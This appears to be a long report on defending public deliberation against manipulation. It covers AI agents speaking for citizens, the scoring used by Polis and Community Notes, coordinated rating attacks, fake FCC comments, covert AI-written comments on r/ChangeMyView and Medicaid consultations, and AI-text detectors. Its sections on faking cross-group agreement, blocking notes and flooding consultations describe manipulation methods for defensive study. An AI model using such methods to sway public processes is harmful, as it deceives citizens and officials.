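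In another 5,947 discussions, with agents again acting for simulated people, Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions. They measured each person's influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one that person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group chooses 25 percent for each, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

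Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferred numbers. Speaking later in the discussion also helped. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on the other four models, and agents built on Mistral Large had less.

Saying more still gives an agent an advantage even when every agent gets the same number of turns, because an agent can take longer turns. An organiser could respond by capping message length, rotating the speaking order and giving everyone the same model. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets but have not tested them.

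#### How people rated it

In the last experiment, 746 people recruited through Prolific each went through three processes in random order, on AI safety topics drawn at random from six:

- **Direct discussion:** the person argued alongside four agents playing other people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them.
- **Single AI:** the policy writer interviewed the person, received four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

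| | Direct discussion | Pluralistic agents | Single AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction out of 10 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the scores on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, but on the ratings in the table the agents closed a little over half of the gap. They also report that the agents closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, and that fairness did not differ significantly between speaking directly and having an agent.

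People's own budgets moved by 15.4 points on average in direct discussion and 13.9 points when they sent an agent. The difference is small, but it matters for a mini-public, which is meant to find out what people think after hearing the arguments, because someone who sends an agent hears fewer of them. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

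These satisfaction ratings are limited evidence about public deliberation, because nobody in the experiment talked with other people, even in the direct discussion, and each person's agent faced only simulated opponents. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly. The ratings also do not show whether the final budget was close to what the public would have chosen.

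#### Who appoints the agents

Anthis and colleagues gave each person one agent, but they note that in any real use somebody would have to choose how many agents take part and whom they represent. Those choices can determine the result. In the tram example, the 20,000 richest residents mostly oppose the line and the other 80,000 mostly support it. If the organiser appoints one agent for each income group, the discussion starts as a tie, although 60% of residents want the tram. If the organiser appoints one agent for every 20,000 people, it starts at four to one in favour. Neither split matches public opinion, because an agent that speaks for a whole group leaves out the minority within it.

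Anthis and colleagues also consider agents that represent organisations, communities or viewpoints such as libertarianism. The organiser would then need a list of viewpoints, and lobbyists would have strong reasons to fight over it. A safer method is to draw individuals by lot and give each an agent, so that the draw determines how many agents there are and whom they represent. The agents might still not represent these people faithfully. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's own leanings during a debate.

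### People who care enough to write

The main objection to selection by lot is that it shuts out the people who care most. About one in 200 Dutch people aged 16 or over received an invitation to the climate assembly. A farmer whose business depended on the outcome had the same chance of being invited as someone with no interest in it, and could do nothing to improve that chance. The farmer may also know something that no assembly member does.

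A lottery also doesn't fully replace keen people with typical ones, because those who are drawn can still refuse. In Vilnius, 54 people won a place, 43 agreed to take part and about 30 came to each session. The proportion who had done voluntary work was 31 percentage points higher than in the Lithuanian population. The assembly was about getting residents to drive less, and Bortkevičiūtė and Petronytė-Urbonavičienė found that the voices of people who mainly drive were less prominent.

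Organisers can answer much of the objection by running an open call alongside the lottery, so that anyone can contribute and the members chosen by lot decide what to make of the contributions. Drenthe did this deliberately, and 6,500 residents filled in a public questionnaire on housing for the assembly to use. During the Dutch climate assembly, more than 30,000 people took part in a parallel consultation, and the members drew on the results.

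An operator could then flood the open call with submissions and distort what the members learn about public opinion. Organisers can guard against this by giving members the arguments without the number of people who made them, and by measuring opinion separately with a survey of a random sample. An operator could still add arguments to the list, but a thousand versions of one argument would appear there only once.

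A farmer who writes to the assembly may reasonably doubt that anyone will read the letter. The assembly can publish how it dealt with each main argument, including those it rejected, but people will see this only if they know the assembly exists. In a survey of Drenthe's residents' panel five months after the last meeting, 54% of respondents had not seen, read or heard anything about the assembly.

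## Ranking statements by agreement across groups

A citizens' assembly avoids floods by limiting who takes part. An organiser who wants to keep a discussion open to everyone can instead change how the forum ranks statements. Most forums put the statements with the most votes or replies at the top, so whoever controls the most accounts can decide what everyone else sees. Bridging-based ranking puts a statement at the top only if people who usually disagree both approve of it. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) call this criterion diverse approval in *Bridging Systems*.

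Suppose 200 drivers and 100 cyclists vote on two ideas for a high street. Removing the cycle lane gets votes from 180 drivers and 20 cyclists. Banning deliveries during the school run gets votes from 130 drivers and 65 cyclists. A simple count ranks removing the cycle lane first, by 200 votes to 195.

The simplest bridging rule, max-min agreement, ranks each statement by its lowest level of agreement in any group. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that used it with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. On the high street, the delivery ban wins under this rule, with a score of 65% against 20% for removing the lane. If an operator adds 1,000 accounts that side with the drivers and want the lane gone, support for removing it rises from 67% to 92% of all voters, but the max-min score for removal stays at 20%.

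The rule depends on knowing who is on which side. The organiser of a dialogue between two nations knows this in advance, but on most questions software has to infer the sides from how people vote. Polis sorts voters into groups, while Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, places them on a scale.

### How Polis scores a statement

Polis is open-source consultation software that dates from 2012. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, explains how it works and analyses 119 conversations held on it:

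1. The organiser writes some opening statements, typically about 23.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to a statement, but they can add their own, of up to 140 characters.
3. The software keeps the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the rows differ most, reduces the table to a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike end up close together.
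4. A clustering method divides the people on the map into between two and five groups.

Polis can then score each statement for what its developers call group-informed consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. If $A_g$ people in group $g$ agreed with a statement and $V_g$ people in that group voted on it, counting passes, the score is

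$$\prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g}{2 + V_g}$$

Each fraction estimates how likely a member of that group is to agree. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate toward one half, most strongly when a group has few votes. If only one person in a group has voted, and voted in favour, the estimate is two-thirds instead of 100%. The formula multiplies the fractions, so a statement needs a high fraction in every group to rank highly.

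| Statement | Drivers | Cyclists | Score | Agreement among all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cycle lane | 181/202 = 0.90 | 21/102 = 0.21 | 0.18 | 67% |
| The same, with 1,000 more votes on the drivers' side | 1,181/1,202 = 0.98 | 21/102 = 0.21 | 0.20 | 92% |
| Ban deliveries during the school run | 131/202 = 0.65 | 66/102 = 0.65 | 0.42 | 65% |

The 1,000 extra votes raise the score from 0.18 to 0.20. Even a million could not raise it above 0.21, because the drivers' fraction cannot exceed 1.

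### What organisers have done with Polis

The typical conversation in Gelauff's data had 332 participants and 128 statements and lasted 11 days. The largest, held in 2018 by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen, had 33,547 participants, who cast over 2 million votes. In 2022 Austria ran five Polis conversations alongside its national climate assembly, and more than 5,000 people took part.

The best-known user is vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process that used Polis when working out how to regulate Uber. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports on a later vTaiwan consultation about regulating AI, in which Polis found five opinion groups. The method it describes uses the statements that divide the groups as the agenda for a live event, where people vote on them, discuss them and vote again. The ranking therefore also identifies which disagreements are worth discussing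 in person.

There is little evidence on how well Polis identifies common ground. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from an algorithm based on voting theory than by the one from Polis. Agreement is also common on Polis, where 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. A vague statement that commits nobody to anything can score very well.

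The groups in a published Polis report are less reliable than they look. Polis updates its map as votes arrive and starts each update from the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the order of the votes. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, 42 of 112 conversations had a different number of groups from the one Polis had reported.

The number of groups affects the scores, because each group adds another fraction to multiply. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 if there are two groups and 0.17 if there are five. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting closes. One useful check is whether the same statements rank highest with two, three and four groups.

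### How Community Notes separates quality from viewpoint

On X, volunteers can write a short note that adds context to a post they think is misleading. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X shows it to everyone only if its score is high enough. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, explain that it places viewpoints on a continuous scale, so it does not have to divide people into groups. The model predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

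$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the average rating across the whole system.
- $i_u$, the rater's intercept, is how generous this rater usually is.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the rater's and the note's positions on the viewpoint scale. Their product is positive when both lean the same way. In practice the scale matches politics closely, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it.
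- $i_n$, the note's intercept, is how helpful people find the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoint explain. This is the note's score.

Software finds the values that best fit all the ratings and recalculates them every hour. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaming Consensus* that if the raters' values are held fixed, scoring one note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis and their ratings on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is $f_n$, and its height at the middle of the viewpoint axis gives $i_n$.

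Suppose the average rating $\mu$ is 0.2 and all the raters have average generosity. Raters at +0.6 on the scale all find a note helpful, and raters at −0.6 all find it unhelpful. The line rises from 0 at −0.6 to 1 at +0.6 and passes through 0.5 at the midpoint, so $i_n$ is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Another 1,000 helpful ratings at +0.6 would not move the line. If both sides instead gave the note an average of 0.9, the line would be flat and $i_n$ would be 0.7.

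The real calculation also includes penalties that pull every value towards zero. The penalty on intercepts is five times as strong as the one on viewpoints, so when support for a note could reflect either its quality or its politics, the model mostly attributes it to politics. The intercept penalty also makes it hard for a note with few ratings to pass.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), as of November 2026 X shows a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40, $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets several other conditions. For a note with ten ratings to reach 0.40, its ratings must exceed what generosity and viewpoint predict by an average of 0.76. With 50 ratings, the required average is 0.47. Since late 2025, a second model has also been able to approve notes with fewer ratings, after the main model has assessed them. A note's status can change for two weeks after the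 note is written, and then it locks.

### Accurate notes that arrive late

The notes that X shows are mostly good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's Community Notes team, cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. In another study, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

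However, only about 9% of notes are ever shown, and they appear on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte cites research showing that about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened before its note appears. Facebook, Instagram and Threads use a similar rule, but only in the United States, according to Meta's *Helpful Community Notes*. Meta published only 6% of proposed notes and concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to other countries.

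Many notes are undecided only because they need more ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met all of the main model's conditions except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Many never will, because 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

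Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes that X has already shown. The rule compares eight measures, including the strength of support and opposition on each side and the number of ratings from each side. Laprevotte tested it by replaying 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 in order. The rule approved 75% of the notes that X had shown and 35,945 that X had not. It approved the notes that both systems approved a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. Raters whom X had sampled found the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X's system had approved.

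A rule that accepts fewer ratings could also make a note easier to rig, since requiring many ratings partly protects against small coordinated groups. Laprevotte's rule includes a safety margin against one hostile rating, which helps a genuine note survive but does nothing against accounts that work together to get a bad one approved.

### AI writes the notes and people rate them

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers connect AI writers that propose Community Notes. These notes are labeled as AI-generated and need the same approval from human raters as any other note. This is one of the few large systems in which agents supply much of the text while people decide what the public sees.

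Within months, AI writers were producing much of the output of Community Notes. By November 2025 the most prolific contributor was a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, with 1,143 notes in eleven weeks (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). According to an early count in Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day. The online publication Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

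X runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. It needs relatively few ratings because it predicts which posts and drafts raters will approve, and deletes notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three.

#### How raters judge AI notes

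R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when AI accounts wrote 7.4% of notes and 13.9% of those shown. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Raters who marked an AI note as unhelpful most often said that the post did not need one, and some of these notes corrected jokes. Raters gave this reason in 50.6% of unhelpful ratings for AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes.

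The gap in approval partly reflects which posts each kind of writer chose. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. This time X showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%) than of the human notes (18.0%). But X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, a median of 22 compared with 51 for the human notes.

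Li and Bakker therefore looked at the 108,169 individual ratings. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was similar among raters on the left, but there was almost none among those on the right. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes were still slightly ahead, at 0.21 against 0.18. On balance, AI notes seem to be at least as good as human notes on the same post with the same audience.

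#### Who sets the agenda

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown to the public per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. R Street found no sign up to March 2026 that people were writing fewer notes. In June, 42% of the posts with a shown note had only AI notes, and 30% had only human ones.

Miller and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. They may be right, but people who had given up competing with the AI would also have written no note. On posts where the Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

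Raters can approve only what somebody has written. R Street warns that a few operators could give the notes a consistent slant. Bridging should catch a left or right slant, but it cannot catch a slant in the choice of topics or one that both sides share. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that one operator, X, runs all six of the AI writers that dominate the system.

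In February 2026 X went further with Collaborative Notes, in which its language model, Grok, drafts a note and revises it in response to people's ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) argues that the system can stay credible only if people still decide which notes are helpful.

### Faking agreement between opposing sides

To get past a bridging rule, an operator has to make support appear to come from several sides. Selvam and colleagues at Stanford and X tested how far this could go on Community Notes by simulating coordinated accounts with different apparent viewpoints, using real ratings from X. With fewer than ten extra ratings, the accounts could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold.

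That figure applies to the core model without X's other protections, and it doesn't account for the genuine raters who would respond once a note became visible. Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 per note, almost all of it for maintaining accounts, each of which needs a phone number. The cost is low because a note needs so few ratings.

X has since added a check that makes this much harder. Some contributors rate notes they happen to see, and others rate notes because X asked them to. X now calculates a second score from only the ratings it asked for, and holds a note back if the two scores differ too much. An operator targeting a note cannot choose whom X asks to rate it, so if X asked 1% of raters, the operator would need 100 times as many accounts. This applies selection by lot to the raters.

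X's other safeguards include:

- looking for accounts that keep rating the same notes in the same way
- requiring at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale
- recalculating each score without the most active 0.1% of raters

The last of these directly addresses participation inequality by requiring more ratings for a note whose score depends on a few very active raters.

#### Blocking is easier than promoting

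An operator needs support from both sides to promote a note, but opposition from one side can be enough to block it. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong et al., 2025), the algorithm became useless when only 5–20% of raters were bad, depending on how polarised the other raters were. Coordinated raters could also suppress the notes they targeted and leave the rest almost unaffected. The simulations used simple data and had fewer safeguards than X.

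Something similar may already have happened. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and gained helpful status within about three hours. The account that had posted the claim then asked the 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this. Researchers found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another made similar requests.

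#### Polis has fewer defences

In the high street example, the groups stayed the same when the operator's accounts arrived. But Polis works out its groups from everyone's votes, and 1,000 accounts would outnumber the 300 residents by more than three to one. If the software put the accounts in one group and all of the residents in the other, the map would no longer show the disagreement between drivers and cyclists. Removing the cycle lane would then score 0.66, and the delivery ban would score less than 0.001 if the accounts voted against it.

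An operator might not need 1,000 accounts, because their number matters less than which group the software puts them in. If it treated 50 accounts as a third group, and they all opposed the delivery ban, the ban's score would fall from 0.42 to 0.008. If it counted 100 accounts as cyclists, they could raise the score for removing the lane from 0.18 to 0.54.

Polis has few barriers to participation by agents. Gelauff notes that its designers favoured easy access over identification. It usually recognises participants by a cookie, so anyone who clears their cookies may count as a new person. Polis normally includes participants in the analysis once they have cast seven votes, which takes a person about a minute and is trivial for an agent.

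As safeguards, an organiser can require an identity check before people vote and can put the highest-ranked statements to a random sample of residents, much as X compares its two scores. If the sample rejects a statement that seemed to bridge the groups, the organiser has reason to suspect manipulation or an unrepresentative crowd.

### When there are too many statements to vote on

Without manipulating any votes, an operator can also submit so many statements that few get enough votes to judge. In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes on X had fewer than the ten ratings a note needs in practice to be shown.

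In Gelauff's data, Polis conversations with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per participant. If that relationship held when AI agents flooded a conversation with ten times as many statements, each participant would cast about 1.5 times as many votes, so each statement would get about 85% fewer. A typical statement would go from 79 votes to about 12. With two groups of equal size, that is about six votes from each, too few to tell an evenly split group from one that mostly agrees.

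Polis adds to the problem by showing new statements more often so that they can collect votes quickly. Under its formula, a statement with no votes is about ten times as likely to come up next as one with 20 votes split evenly between agree and disagree. A steady stream of new statements would therefore keep pushing older ones out of sight.

The organiser can keep the list of statements short. In conversations with a small set of approved statements, the median participant voted on 93% of them, compared with 15% in conversations where the list kept growing. Participants spent about the same time in both. Organisers already reject about 45% of the statements participants submit, but someone has to read each one first, so a flood of submissions would overload the moderators before it reached the voters.

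X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on how people rate its notes. It takes the writer's recent notes, subtracts the number rated unhelpful from the number rated helpful, and divides by the total. A writer with a result of 10% may submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20% up to 500. If raters have rejected eight of the writer's last ten notes that got a verdict, the limit drops to two a day. Unlike an ordinary rate limit, this penalizes writers for submitting poor notes.

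The approach could work on a forum with enough active raters. It suits a consultation less well, because most residents write only once and have no record to judge. The limit also applies per account, and X itself runs several accounts. New AI writers must have a verified phone number and pass automated quality checks on 50 trial notes, which slows but does not stop an operator who keeps opening new accounts.

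### Good proposals that never bridge

Some proposals deserve attention even though they will never win approval from every group. Suppose someone on the high street asks for a night bus for hospital staff. Of the 200 drivers, 30 agree, 10 disagree and 160 pass because it does not affect them. Of the 100 cyclists, 15 agree, 5 disagree and 80 pass. Three times as many people support the bus as oppose it, but because passes count as votes, its score is 31/202 × 16/102, or about 0.02. That is far below the score for removing the cycle lane, even though four in five cyclists did not support removing it.

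A small minority may not appear as a group. Polis never reports more than five groups, and in three-quarters of Gelauff's conversations it reported two. The hospital staff would be spread among the drivers and cyclists, and the result would not show that they had voted alike on the one question that mattered to them.

On divisive questions, one side can block a true statement by rejecting it. R Street found that X showed 5.7% of human-written notes about politics, compared with 11.2% of those about celebrities and entertainment. X showed 15.8% of AI-written notes about politics, partly because raters less often found them argumentative or biased. Careful wording therefore helps, but it has limits. DiResta, who built a note writer to correct election rumours, describes the claim that US elections are rigged as an article of faith in Donald Trump's movement. A note that contradicts this claim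 will struggle to win approval from both sides, however good its sources.

Polis can also list the statements that best distinguish each group from the others, and an organiser can publish these beside the ones with support across groups. Disagreements that a list of common ground would leave out then stay visible, and can go on to a live discussion, as happened in Taiwan. The statement about the night bus would probably appear on neither list, since drivers and cyclists supported it at the same low rate. To find it, someone has to look at how the people who took a side voted, or read the statements one by one.

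## Checking, grouping and reporting what was received

Bridging-based ranking works on short statements that people can vote on. Most consultations collect free text instead, and a team has to decide which submissions are genuine, work out what they argue and report the result publicly.

Two American cases show how much each step can achieve. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received almost 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all data alike. In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, received more than 20,000 emails opposing rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Its board then rejected the rules.

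### Timing and sending addresses

Each submission comes with a record of when it arrived and usually of the email or network address it came from. These records are easy to check, and a well-written text doesn't hide them, so they are a good place to start. The team has to save them from the first day because it can't reconstruct them later.

Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (2017) found nine occasions when more than 75,000 comments reached the FCC in the same second, according to MediaPost's *Net Neutrality Commenters Used Fake Names, Temporary Emails, Canned Language*. Six of these batches opposed the net neutrality rules and three supported them. People could not have submitted that many comments by hand at once, so software must have sent them. But the FCC let organisations upload comments in bulk, so a petition with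 real signatories could arrive the same way. Fight for the Future complained in *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) that Pew's analysis lumped ordinary campaigning together with fraud.

A surge can also have an innocent explanation. On 7 May 2017 the comedian John Oliver spent 19 minutes on television attacking the repeal and asked viewers to submit comments, and more than 2.1 million arrived within five days. Before setting a burst aside, officials should look for a broadcast, a newsletter or a deadline that could have caused it. The UK health department had stronger grounds for setting responses aside in the vaping consultation, where suspicious timing coincided with few network addresses and impossible routes through the form.

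Email addresses need similar care. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that some of the messages in Southern California looked as if different people had sent them but came from a single address belonging to CiviClick, a company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. The shared address shows that the senders used one tool, but they could still be real people, because campaign platforms often send messages for real supporters.

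Officials can learn from a shared address whom to ask. Near San Francisco, at least 85 letters about a similar rule came from a software company that uses AI. An advocacy group, the Bay Area Council, had paid for them, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). The oil company Chevron, a member of the council, gave it about $150,000 in the quarter of the campaign, though neither would say what the money was for. An agency could ask the company who its client was and what record it has of each person's consent. CiviClick's chief executive has said that the Southern California campaign contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% of them responded, and the company should have a record of when each of those people agreed.

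### Identical and nearly identical texts

Software can find exact copies in seconds, even among millions of comments. The Pew Research Center found that only about 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, and that seven texts made up 38% of the total.

To find near-copies, the software can cut each comment into overlapping runs of three words and compare the runs. The similarity of two comments is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in both together. Suppose three people write:

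- Please reject this rule because it will raise costs for families like mine.
- Please reject this rule because it will raise bills for families like mine.
- I live on a pension and can't afford a new heater.

The first two sentences have 11 runs each. They differ by one word, which changes three runs in each, so they share 8 of 14 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.57. The third sentence makes much the same point but shares no runs with either, so its similarity to both is 0. A team might cluster comments whose similarity is above 0.5, then read some pairs just above and below that threshold to check that it is in the right place. With 20,000 comments there are about 200 million pairs, but standard shortcuts let the software skip most of them.

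This method worked in 2017 because people who wanted large numbers of submissions copied text. A language model can write 20,000 letters that are no more alike than the first and third sentences. Software can still group them by meaning, because a model can turn each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. But strangers also make the same point, so grouping by meaning shows which texts make the same argument and gives little evidence of a common source.

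Even exact copies are weak evidence of fraud, because real people can sign form letters. The useful result of this step is a list of clusters, with the number of different people who signed the submissions in each.

### Asking the named senders

The most direct check is to ask people whether they wrote the messages sent in their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them.

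The cybersecurity team at Southern California's air district asked a sample of people whether they had sent a comment or let someone send it for them, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Takemura puts the number of people contacted at 172, and Planning Magazine at roughly 175. Five replied, of whom two confirmed their letters and three had no knowledge of them.

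It is tempting to conclude that 60% of the emails were fake. For a proportion $\hat p$ found among $n$ replies, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true proportions that fit the result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. With $\hat p = 0.6$ and $n = 5$, the interval for the true share runs from 23% to 88%.

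Even that range assumes that the five people who replied were typical of everyone whose name was on an email, and they may not have been. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name may be especially keen to reply, or may take the district's message for a scam because they don't remember writing. Invented people can't reply at all. The false share of the sample could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all 167 people who didn't reply had really written, to 98.8%, if none of them had. The district was right to call the check inconclusive.

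Each of the three denials is still evidence that somebody used a person's name without permission, but the sample cannot show how often this happened.

Contacting more people in the same way would be inefficient. Estimating the share to within 10 points either way takes about 96 replies. At the district's response rate, that means writing to some 3,300 people, nearly all of whom would still not reply. A better method would be to choose 100 people at random and pursue them by phone and post. If 80 answered and 48 of those denied writing, the true share of denials in the sample would lie between 48% and 68%, whatever the other 20 would have said. Consultations could make this easier by asking for a phone number and permission to check.

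#### What a full investigation found

Arbel (2021) reports that the New York Attorney General's office found nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million net neutrality comments to be fake. The office investigated for almost four years and could demand company records, which a consultation team cannot do.

About 8.5 million of the fake comments opposed net neutrality. Broadband companies had paid more than $4 million to lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketers, to find supporters. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), the investigators found no evidence that the companies knew of the fraud. Law&Crime reports that the fake comments used real people's names and personal details without their consent.

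Another 9.3 million fake comments under invented names supported net neutrality. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

Officials need different checks to catch the two kinds of fraud. Letters to invented people go unanswered, and their addresses are often temporary. When somebody has taken a real person's name, the address is ordinary and the person lives where the form says, so officials can discover the fraud only by asking that person or by getting the records of whoever sent the comment.

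### Why the text no longer shows who wrote it

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested whether officials could tell machine-written comments from real ones. Weiss used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid health programme and submitted them to the federal website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. When Weiss asked people to sort a mixture of real and generated comments, they were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew the comments.

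From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a harder test on r/ChangeMyView, where readers could argue back. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in about four months, and the researchers reported in a draft that no member of the forum had raised the concern that AI had written them. Some members may have suspected it without saying so, because the forum's rules forbid accusing others of arguing in bad faith. Reddit later said that it had detected many of the accounts. Unlike members, who see only an account's comments, a platform can see how the account behaves across the whole site.

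Practice seems to help readers recognize AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use language models for writing to judge whether 300 articles, half of them by AI, were written by a person or by AI. The majority vote of five such people was wrong on only one article.

#### Detectors and false accusations

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a model wrote a passage. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI reported that its own caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it in 2023, six months after launch. The same year, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. A consultation that relied on such a tool would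 have thrown out many comments from immigrants.

The best detectors have since improved greatly. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial products and an open-source one on many kinds of text. One product, Pangram, wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of human-written texts while catching nearly all of the AI text. The others missed much more AI text when held to that limit. New models keep appearing, so an agency would have to repeat such a test on comments like those it receives.

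Even a low error rate produces many false accusations if few comments are AI-written. If a consultation receives 20,000 comments, almost all written by people, a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text would falsely flag nearly 200 of them.

| AI-written comments among the 20,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
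| 10,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 180 | 9% |
| 200 | 180 | 198 | 52% |

Even a perfect AI detector would not show whether the named sender approved a comment. It would have passed all the comments sent under stolen names in 2017, because people wrote the texts. It would flag a comment from a disabled resident who dictated two sentences to a chatbot and approved the result. CiviClick, which sells AI tools that personalise messages, denies having used AI in Southern California. Even if that is true, the case is just as serious, because three people disowned letters sent in their names. A detector's result can be a reason to contact the sender, but officials should not discard a comment on that basis alone.

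### Grouping by argument

Once officials have set aside submissions they can show to be false, they can sort the rest by what they argue. The usual method is to read a random sample, list the arguments in it, and assign each submission to one or more arguments on the list. Two people should sort some of the same submissions independently. If they often disagree, the list is too vague.

About 250 people joined the meeting at which Southern California's board voted. Many opponents worried about the price of new appliances and the home upgrades they required, or about strain on the power grid. Others objected to a mandate, but officials said the rules did not contain one, since people could still buy gas heaters. An official can investigate the concerns about prices and the grid, and correct the claim about a mandate, whether 20 people raised them or 20,000 did. If the emails made no other arguments,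 grouping them would have shown the board that they added nothing to what it heard at the meeting.

#### Officials' own AI tools

Governments increasingly use models to sort responses. The UK government's tool, Consult, proposes themes from the free-text answers, officials edit them, and the model then assigns each answer to the themes. In its first live use, in 2025, it sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the government reported that the results almost matched the officials' own. Later that year it sorted some 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. At five minutes each, reading those responses would have taken people more than 4,000 hours.

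Such tools relieve the overload, but they could let the number of messages influence officials again. If a model drafts the list of themes by reading comments in batches, and one argument fills most of every batch, that argument will probably appear first and in the most detail. An argument that three people made may disappear when the model merges the lists from each batch. Officials who know that an inbox reflects one campaign may then read a summary that gives no sign of the campaign.

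There is little direct evidence on whether repetition sways summaries of consultations. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung et al., 2024) tested a related question by having models summarise sets of documents that disagreed, such as film reviews. The summaries changed too little when the proportion of positive and negative reviews changed, and too much when only the order of the reviews changed. The models tested are now old, and current ones may do better. But the result suggests that an overall summary is a poor guide to how many people hold each view, and that it could overstate or understate support for a view.

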